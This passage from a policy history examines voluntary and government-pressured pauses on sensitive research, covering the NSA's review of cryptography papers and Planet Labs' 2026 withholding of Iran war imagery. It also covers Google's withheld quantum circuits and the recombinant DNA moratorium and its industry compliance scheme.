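The magazine's refusal cost it about $250,000 in legal expenses, and Warren declined to make the government repay them. In September 1980 the government confirmed it would not prosecute anyone. No higher court ever ruled on whether the state can own a private citizen's ideas about nuclear weapons from the moment they exist, so the government could still threaten others with that claim.

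Officials understood that this uncertainty was useful to them. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the department relied mainly on the threat of using the law, rather than on the law itself. Eric Fygi, its deputy general counsel, answered that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases", but denied that the department was deliberately trying to frighten scientists.

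The threat of prosecution was weaker for people outside government than it looked. According to McCloskey's account in the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, Justice Department and FBI witnesses saw little hope of convicting private citizens, because prosecutors would have to prove that the defendants meant to harm the United States or had reason to believe they would. The government could prosecute its own scientists without proving this, and it could investigate them at work. A company like KMS needed clearances and permission from the same officials, so its position was closer to that of government scientists than to that of a magazine.

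### Satellite images of the Iran war

Commercial satellite companies also depend on the state, partly because it buys their images. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March Planet Labs, a California satellite imaging company, announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, as Antiwar.com reported in *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*. Later that month the company imposed a 14-day delay on images of the Middle East.

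On 4 April Planet emailed customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, including those dating back to 9 March. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Planet had said an earlier delay was meant to keep adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies.

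Planet said it would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, and that it would decide on these exceptions itself. The arrangement was therefore closer to a request to withhold a product than to a government review, in which officials would examine the images and decide what the public could see.

Planet's largest American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), gave a different account. It told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026). Yet Vantor had also restricted who could order new pictures, or buy existing ones, of areas where American and allied forces were operating. It said it had reserved the right to do this for years. Vantor works closely with the US government, so it may have known what officials would want without being asked.

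Planet complied with a request, not a published order, so it probably could have refused. But American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, which gives officials leverage, and refusing could also have damaged sales. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to investigate wars, argues that companies listen because the American government is "their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). He opposes the restrictions, but his explanation is plausible and compatible with Planet's concern about attacks. For a company in this position, the only reward for complying may be keeping its existing business.

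The indefinite hold lasted about three months. In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. But by the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding pictures of the war at Washington's request. Administration officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial images to target American military sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

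Journalists looked for substitutes. Evan Hill, a *Washington Post* reporter, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his team would normally have used recent pictures from American companies. For one story, it instead relied on images from Iran and less detailed ones from a European science satellite.

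## Why did cryptographers let the National Security Agency see their papers first?

American cryptographers let the National Security Agency (NSA) see their papers because the review was a small burden and they had reason to fear something stricter. Under the scheme they adopted in the early 1980s, authors sent a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time, and could ignore the agency's advice. By then one NSA employee had warned researchers that they might face prosecution, and the agency had put two groups of inventors under secrecy orders, though neither step stopped the research.

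The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Before the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work in cryptography, and users of a cipher had to share a secret key before they could communicate. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key, which is the only one that can decrypt it.

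Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this idea in November 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote up a practical version, now called RSA. Its security depends partly on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. According to Rivest's *On the growth of cryptography* (2026), British intelligence later revealed that its staff had secretly invented both methods earlier in the decade.

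The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from published research that their existing ciphers were weak. It also worried about American codes, because a single paper could shorten the life of equipment that the government expected to use for decades. In 1982 the government was still using some equipment designed soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on machines meant to last until 2030, according to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a study for the National Academy of Sciences.

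### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 a member named J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's work. He said that cryptography came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export controls on weapons, and that the society and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

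Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium in October. Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether the group could go ahead.

Schwartz thought publication was legal. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research on cryptography, and a prosecution under the arms export law might fail on First Amendment grounds. But he could not promise that a court would agree. Hellman recalled him saying that Stanford would defend the researchers but "we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak, because the university would find it harder to justify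 paying their legal bills and a long case would do more damage to a young researcher. They at first wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on stage while Hellman gave their papers.

The government did nothing, which is good evidence that other researchers could have published safely, though nobody knew that beforehand. Hellman later regretted how he had made the decision. He said he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right, although he would still have done most of the same things.

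The MIT group's work was spreading even faster. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, and the inventors offered a technical report to anybody who sent a stamped envelope. About 7,000 people asked for one. The formal paper followed in February 1978.

The NSA had already missed one chance to intervene when it reviewed and approved the application for the National Science Foundation (NSF) grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. The agency "did not spot the threat" because the proposal was so general, according to an internal NSA history cited by Stanford Magazine.

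The Justice Department undermined Meyer's argument in May 1978, when it told the President's science adviser that it considered the arms export rules unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. It added that a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

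Officials did not publish this opinion, and it became public only at a hearing in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. For nearly two years, therefore, cryptographers had to weigh the risk of prosecution without knowing that the Justice Department doubted the rules. Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, disagreed with the opinion and preferred a 1978 appeals court ruling that had upheld export controls on technical data about missile parts. The Justice Department replied that this ruling concerned data used to build military equipment and did not settle the question for cryptographic ideas.

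### Two secrecy orders and their reversal

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device to protect computer data. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested.

He could not easily have obeyed the order. He first heard of it by telephone, while students waiting in his office listened. The order required him to name everyone to whom he had sent his technical report, but his department might already have sent copies to anyone who asked its secretary. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked the report.

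The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the NSF, which had supported Davida's research, and newspapers reported the story. The patent office withdrew the order in June, after about eight weeks. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already public. He said the NSA would never have sought an order if Davida had simply published in academic journals.

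At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which its inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, wanted to sell. Inman had approved this order himself. NSA reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was dangerous, and he decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The patent office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, after almost six months, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

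Both orders imposed compulsory holds, and both ended after public protest. Inman told Congress that the Nicolai order had even helped market the scrambler, since customers would assume a device the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. He set up a board of senior staff that had to approve any future request for an order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

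### Papers held back on request

Some authors were already withholding papers without being ordered to. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician and an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee in 1980 that the NSA had caused three articles to be withheld in the journal's first three years. Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories withdrew an accepted article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, dropped plans to submit an article on prime numbers after somebody pressured their superiors.

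The third article was Deavours's own 100-page account of how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA voluntarily and asked for a reply within about two weeks. After about three months, the agency called and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours agreed. He told congressional staff that he did not want to harm the United States by accident, but had "wanted a decent reason".

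His case is the clearest example of a voluntary pause in this period, and it shows how such cooperation can break down. The NSA often could not explain its objection without revealing the secret it wanted to protect, so authors had to trust its judgment of the danger, even when the subject was forty years old. The House committee thought the agency relied on that trust too readily and risked exhausting authors' goodwill.

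### From legislation to a voluntary scheme

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options for responding to the new research: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily. Stanford Magazine, drawing on NSA documents and Hellman's recollection, reports that Inman first tried to get a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which private ideas about nuclear weapons can become Restricted Data. The NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was reluctant to limit academic freedom.

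Inman nevertheless continued to raise the possibility of a law in public. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He asked for a dialogue with academics, said he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, and implied that the administration might propose legislation within months. In a speech the following January, he said that any restriction on publication should cover only a small core of critical information, and that the government should have to justify the restriction in court and compensate those who lost money.

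It is hard to tell how seriously researchers took the threat. They could not see the NSA's own pessimistic assessment of its chances in Congress. A House bill in May 1980 would have gone further than Inman's public proposals by letting the Defense Secretary forbid publication of information about anything on the weapons export list, which included cryptographic devices. The bill was still in committee that September, but it gave cryptographers a reason to prefer a scheme they had helped to write.

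Davida's secrecy order and Inman's appeal for a dialogue led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society. Baum, who as chancellor had defended him, chaired the group.

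Schwartz asked the group to assume, for the sake of progress, that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. The members had to take this on faith because they had no security clearances and had not sought any. In May they voted 7-1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without committing to recommend one. Deavours, who attended as an observer, complained that few of them knew anything about cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA. In mid-September, the group's public members still had no copy of the Justice Department opinion, although the House subcommittee had released it months earlier.

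The Public Cryptography Study Group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. Peter Denning (1981) published the *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal.

Under the group's proposal, the NSA would first consult the technical societies and then decide which areas of research to cover. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly, with any request for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by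 the President's science adviser. Even if the committee sided with the NSA, the author and the journal could still publish.

Davida was the only member who refused to endorse the scheme. He argued against any restraint and doubted that anybody could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real ciphers. He had told Congress that microprocessors let people turn an abstract procedure into a working machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

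His fear was reasonable, because Inman had sought such a law and Schwartz had asked the group to accept on faith that the danger was real. Susan Landau shared his unease, writing in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from government restraint until the NSA obtained this agreement. But the scheme did not become compulsory.

### What the review changed

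By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, according to Wallerstein. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not say whether either paper was changed.

These figures suggest high participation, because only a few dozen people outside government worked on cryptography at the time, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. But some authors would have sent their papers anyway. MIT, for example, routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so the scheme required almost nothing new of it. The scheme also gave authors comments from people who probably knew more about cryptography than anybody else.

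The NSA was less satisfied. It disliked the precedent of a purely voluntary system and thought it risky to review a paper for security while a journal was also considering it. It mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. The scheme was poorly suited to that case because an author with a discovery as important as public-key cryptography would have had the most to gain by publishing quickly, and the NSA could not have stopped them. Hellman pointed out that researchers who could not publish a paper would "give 100 talks" about it first.

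The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The review had depended on a small field where most researchers knew one another, and the spread of computers brought in many more people with commercial reasons to publish or sell their work.

Inman also came to think that the danger had been smaller than he feared. Foreign users adopted the new ciphers more slowly than the NSA had predicted, so it lost less intelligence than expected. He eventually said that, given the same choice again, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect American companies and government data. Having run the agency, he had no obvious reason to play down the harm, but a recollection several decades later cannot establish how much intelligence the NSA lost.

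### Review as a condition of funding

The NSA had more influence over grants than over finished papers. In June 1975 an NSF grant holder who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund research on cryptography. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field while he checked. Six days later, the NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law.

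Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all work on cryptography. He told them he had already checked that claim. He agreed to let NSA staff comment on the technical quality of proposals, but would not accept secret advice to reject a proposal without explanation.

In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman then phoned him and offered NSA funding for those parts. Adleman declined because he worried that the agency might classify his work and cut off the funds if he objected. After *Science* and the *New York Times* reported the dispute, the NSF approved his grant in December.

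The grant required Adleman to tell the NSF about any result that might need classification, and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected when Rivest faced the same requirement, partly because the university already sent its papers to the NSA. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had negotiated a different clause.

Adleman's condition was stricter than the voluntary scheme because it could delay a paper, and the review could end in classification instead of advice. A researcher could avoid it by declining the money, but that was costly for a university scientist. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), such clauses were among several practices that caused conflict between academic cryptographers and the government.

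### IBM's secret design principles

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and that banks used widely. That year, Walter Tuchman of IBM told a government workshop that when the company sought permission to export the cipher, it discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA asked IBM not to reveal them, and the National Bureau of Standards, which issued the standard, confirmed that the designers had agreed.

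IBM needed an export licence, and the NSA did the technical evaluation of applications for cryptography. By the definition used here, this was a pause under threat, although Tuchman did not describe any explicit pressure. The pause had no end date. IBM could accept this because it was still free to sell the cipher and withheld only the reasons for the design.

The secrecy was more of a problem for outsiders, who could examine the cipher but not learn why IBM had built it that way. Some suspected the NSA had deliberately weakened it. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design, but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient.

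Documents declassified much later show that the NSA pushed hard to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that IBM compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key, and a 48-bit key would have had about 1/65,000 as many. The NSA's involvement changed the product as well as what IBM said about it. The Study Group's scheme never gave the agency comparable influence over academic work, because IBM wanted a government standard and an export licence, while most academics wanted only to publish.

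### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google published a paper on how future quantum computers could break elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. Quantum computers use the physics of very small objects to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. Google's researchers had found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic-curve keys with considerably fewer resources than earlier estimates: about 1,175 logical qubits, which are a quantum computer's error-corrected units, and about 2.6 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates. They concluded that an early quantum computer might break a key in as little as nine minutes.

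Google published these figures but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that would carry out the attack. It instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a claim is true without learning the information behind it. Google said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that it had "engaged with the U.S. government" and wanted to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. SecurityWeek reported that Google had developed the approach in coordination with the government.

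Neither description shows that officials asked for secrecy, or that they examined the circuits and decided what Google could release. The case is therefore better evidence that a company will consult the government than that it will wait for a government review. Google also gave up less than Davida or Deavours had, because it announced the result, received the credit and withheld only the method.

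Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, wrote that he was not hard to persuade because he had always wanted to publish a zero-knowledge proof. Like the 1939 plan to record the dates of physics papers without printing them, the proof let scientists show what they had achieved before explaining how.

But a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to show an even better attack. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited errors in Google's code and had not found such an attack. Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims still stood. If Google had published the circuits, other researchers could have checked the result directly.

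Gidney and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year. Circuits for attacking elliptic curves use the same components as other quantum circuits, such as adders and multipliers, and the step that uses the most computing resources is a multiplication. Anyone who published a better way to multiply on a quantum computer would therefore improve the attack. Researchers would have had to withhold a lot of ordinary work as well to keep the circuits secret for long.

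Other researchers reproduced and improved the circuits within about two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). The attack needed a future machine, so it posed no immediate threat. At most, those two months gave the operators of vulnerable systems slightly longer to start replacing their cryptography before the details became public.

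Justin Drake, who also co-wrote the paper, nevertheless expects researchers to withhold the best methods from now on, for moral or commercial reasons or because of government pressure. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* reports that the Bitcoin investor Nic Carter compared Google's decision to the physicists' censorship of 1940. The two cases are more alike in motive than in result. The physicists kept the discovery of plutonium out of print for about five years, but they were helped by a war that had silenced most of their foreign rivals, and Google had no such help.

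## Did companies follow the scientists who paused recombinant DNA work?

The best-documented company, the American drug maker Eli Lilly, stopped its recombinant DNA work in 1974 when academic biologists called for a pause. In 1979 it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, for permission to grow engineered bacteria in bulk, although no law required this. But NIH could not punish a company that broke its rules, and some younger firms chose where to put their laboratories partly to avoid stricter local rules.

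Recombinant DNA is made by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. By 1974 researchers had put frog and fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The technique gave biologists a new way to study genes and later let companies use bacteria to make drugs such as insulin.

Part of the danger came from the bacterium most researchers used, *Escherichia coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or part of a tumour virus, the bacteria might escape from the laboratory and spread the added DNA. Scientists could not rule this out, though none had shown that it would happen.

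Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off one such experiment. In 1971 he planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists and eventually postponed the experiment.

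Berg's decision did not restrain anyone else. One of his graduate students, Janet Mertz, soon made a discovery that greatly simplified the technique, and other laboratories moved ahead while his group paused, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Within about two years, scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA that carry genes between cells, for the same kind of experiment Berg had abandoned. He told Time in *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" by the requests.

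### The Berg letter

In 1973 biologists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards of recombinant DNA. The Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

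The committee did not ask for a halt to all recombinant DNA work. It said only that researchers should think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

No official had asked for this pause, but the committee asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory body to study the hazards and write guidelines. A government agency would therefore help decide how the work resumed. NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

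Many scientists protested the moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so "universally" is hard to prove. It is plausible because the letter calling for the moratorium covered only some experiments and promised a meeting within months. The eleven signatories also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the technique's pioneers, who would face the same restriction they were asking others to accept.

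Lilly's research chief, Irving Johnson, later wrote in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* that his company also halted its recombinant DNA work until after the international meeting. Lilly was worried about a future shortage of insulin, which it extracted from pig and cattle pancreases, and had been considering genetic engineering as an alternative. Johnson had an interest in making Lilly look responsible, but he also criticised the rules that resulted from the meeting as too strict, which makes his account more credible.

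About 150 scientists attended the meeting, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if researchers took precautions suited to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The full pause therefore lasted about seven months for most of the deferred work. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, so the riskiest experiments waited at least 23 months, and the guidelines continued to prohibit some of them.

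Scientists became less willing to wait as the months passed. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, wrote that by the spring of 1976 the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". The voluntary pause had lasted long enough for rules to be written, but he doubted that it would last much longer. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he gave this as one reason he issued the guidelines before NIH had finished an environmental review.

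### Rules attached to grants

The guidelines matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice at P1 to airlocks and sealed cabinets at P4. Researchers also had to use weakened organisms that would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned releasing engineered organisms into the environment and growing more than 10 litres of culture, unless, for the latter, researchers had thoroughly characterised the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences.

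NIH enforced these rules through its grants. *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, says that if a scientist broke them, the agency could cut off money for that project or for every project at the institution. Universities therefore had good reason to control careless researchers. The guidelines at first bound only NIH-supported research, but other federal agencies later agreed to require them too (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

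Companies that paid for their own research could not lose a grant for ignoring the guidelines. Fredrickson met about 30 industry representatives, including some from drug and chemical companies, three weeks before he issued the guidelines. They hesitated to promise to comply, mainly because they feared having to reveal commercial secrets. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all private research and recommended a new law.

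Even the threat of losing grants did not always make researchers follow the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned an insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified as safe. On 19 March he destroyed the bacteria on the advice of the head of his laboratory, who had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. The university announced the cloning in May without mentioning the breach. NIH's director learned of the breach only because a reporter from *Science* called, and a Senate subcommittee later demanded an explanation.

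The breach involved no known danger, and obeying the rule would probably have delayed the group by only weeks. But the group was racing to clone the gene, and NIH relied largely on researchers and universities to report their own violations. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations by 1981. It thought this small number could mean either that scientists were complying or that NIH was not finding out about violations.

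### The voluntary scheme for industry

Members of Congress tried to bring companies under the rules. They introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977–78, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against the strictest provisions. They were also becoming less worried about the risks, partly because infectious disease specialists doubted that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. In June 1978 six senators, including Edward Kennedy, the sponsor of a leading bill, acknowledged that Congress would probably not pass a law and urged the administration to use its existing powers.

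At the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in December 1978 that it intended to require any company seeking approval for a product made with recombinant DNA to show that it had followed the NIH guidelines. Several respondents to the announcement questioned whether the FDA had the authority to regulate private research. The FDA never issued the rule. Instead, Fredrickson and the FDA's commissioner drafted procedures for voluntary compliance, which NIH added to its guidelines in January 1980.

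Under the scheme, a company set up a biosafety committee like a university's, registered its projects with NIH, and asked permission for anything the guidelines prohibited. The 10-litre limit mattered most, because a factory could not make a drug in such small batches. To exceed it, a company had to explain why it needed to, provide evidence that the DNA was harmless, and state the containment level it would use. At first it also had to describe its equipment and laboratory practices, but the advisory committee dropped the equipment requirement in September 1980.

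The scheme also addressed the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. Federal agencies must normally release their records to anyone who asks, but trade secrets and some other information are exempt. Before formally submitting its papers, a company could show them to a government lawyer or official who handled requests for records. If that person decided the government would have to release the papers, the company got them back. The advisory committee also discussed companies' applications in private.

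These protections weakened the review. A company could withhold information it considered a trade secret even when the health department disagreed, and some committee members who objected to closed meetings refused to attend them. The committee also had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began reviewing applications for large-scale production.

Lilly applied first, in June 1979. It had hired Genentech, a new California company, to work on human insulin. The companies had announced in September 1978 that bacteria could make it, but Lilly still had to produce it in large quantities. The advisory committee recommended approval in September 1979, and in October NIH's director allowed Lilly to use 150-litre containers. In 1980 NIH raised the limit to 2,000 litres, after Lilly submitted detailed engineering plans and officials visited its plant.

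The first request took about four months. Lilly won approval to sell its insulin in 1982, and by early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon (about 38,000-litre) tanks. Johnson thought the 10-litre limit had never been reasonable. He wrote that the scientists at Asilomar had chosen it because ordinary laboratory centrifuges could not conveniently handle more, and that drug companies were used to containing much larger volumes.

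The review could influence how a company worked. NIH approved some early requests, for volumes of up to 750 litres, only on condition that its observers could inspect the plant, and it carried out at least one inspection. The committee also rejected one application after a member pointed out that the species supplying the DNA could make a powerful nerve poison, a fact the applicant had not mentioned. The Office of Technology Assessment does not say whether that application was commercial or academic.

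Some members still thought the committee was lending its reputation to companies it could not control. In May 1979 it voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but Califano kept the scheme voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the members were approving projects without authority over them.

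### What companies gained

Compliance helped companies avoid a statute with penalties, which might have been stricter than the NIH guidelines and would probably have changed more slowly. NIH loosened the guidelines considerably in 1978, and by 1981 scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels.

The bills of 1977 cannot fully explain why companies complied, because Lilly applied in June 1979, a year after the senators had admitted that legislation was unlikely. The FDA's proposal was a more immediate reason. Whether or not the agency had the power to regulate research, Lilly needed its approval to sell insulin and had little to gain by antagonising it. Lilly's wait was therefore a pause under mild threat, while its decision to stop in 1974 looks more like a voluntary pause.

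Companies also had reason to worry about lawsuits. If engineered bacteria injured somebody, a court would probably have compared the company's precautions with the guidelines, so following them offered some protection. The precautions cost drug makers little, because they already took similar steps to keep their products free of contamination.

As another reward, patent applicants who certified that they had complied with the guidelines could have their inventions processed up to six months sooner, according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Applicants could ignore any part of the guidelines that would make them lose patent or trade-secret rights. Inventors in cryptography, by contrast, risked a secrecy order if they applied for a patent at about this time.

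The rules put some American companies at a disadvantage. Two European groups gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the guidelines prohibited it in the United States, and some drug companies had to wait while they built better containment facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment found little other information about the effects on competition. It also worried that newer firms, which had not lived through the period when a law seemed inevitable, would be more tempted to take shortcuts.

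### Cambridge makes the rules compulsory

Congress would not halt recombinant DNA work, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. He held hearings on whether such work belonged in a crowded city, and that summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all of it. Scientists elsewhere were about to resume work under the new NIH guidelines, but those in Cambridge had to wait.

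The council also appointed a review board, whose members included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. The board recommended allowing the research under rules stricter than NIH's. The council then banned P4 work and required other recombinant DNA research to follow the guidelines, with oversight by a city committee. David Baltimore, an MIT scientist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that these rules rested on the city's power to protect public health, which did not depend on who paid for the research.

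At first, companies tried to avoid such rules. Genentech chose a site in South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand regulation. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, did important cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he expected delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Biogen nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its executives thought the city's rules were settled, while neighbouring towns might impose new ones at any time. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped negotiate a replacement. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to having its permit reviewed every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.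 The ordinance the council passed in April 1981 required an annual inspection instead of an annual permit review.

The Genetics Institute, another young company, faced local opposition where there were no settled rules. In 1981 residents of Somerville, next to Cambridge, objected to the company's planned laboratory, and the city considered banning the research. The company gave up on the site, opened in Boston after another dispute, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and taxes. The company's chief executive recalled that the mayor promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but privately said he wanted the company there.

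Biogen and the Genetics Institute show that companies may prefer a strict rule to an uncertain one, especially before they build something expensive. But both also wanted to be near particular universities. Genentech had less reason to accept strict rules because it could find a suitable site elsewhere.

### Frost bacteria leave the laboratory

Field tests caused a longer delay. Some common bacteria make a protein that helps ice form on plants. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 1982 that removing one gene stopped the bacteria from making it. He proposed spraying the altered bacteria on crops so they would replace the natural ones and protect the plants from frost.

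Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, California, wanted to test the same idea on strawberries. NIH's original guidelines had banned any release into the environment, and later versions allowed it only after a special review. By then officials doubted that a voluntary scheme was enough for companies. In February 1984 the staff of a congressional subcommittee urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take a larger role and urged NIH's committee to stop reviewing projects that NIH did not fund.

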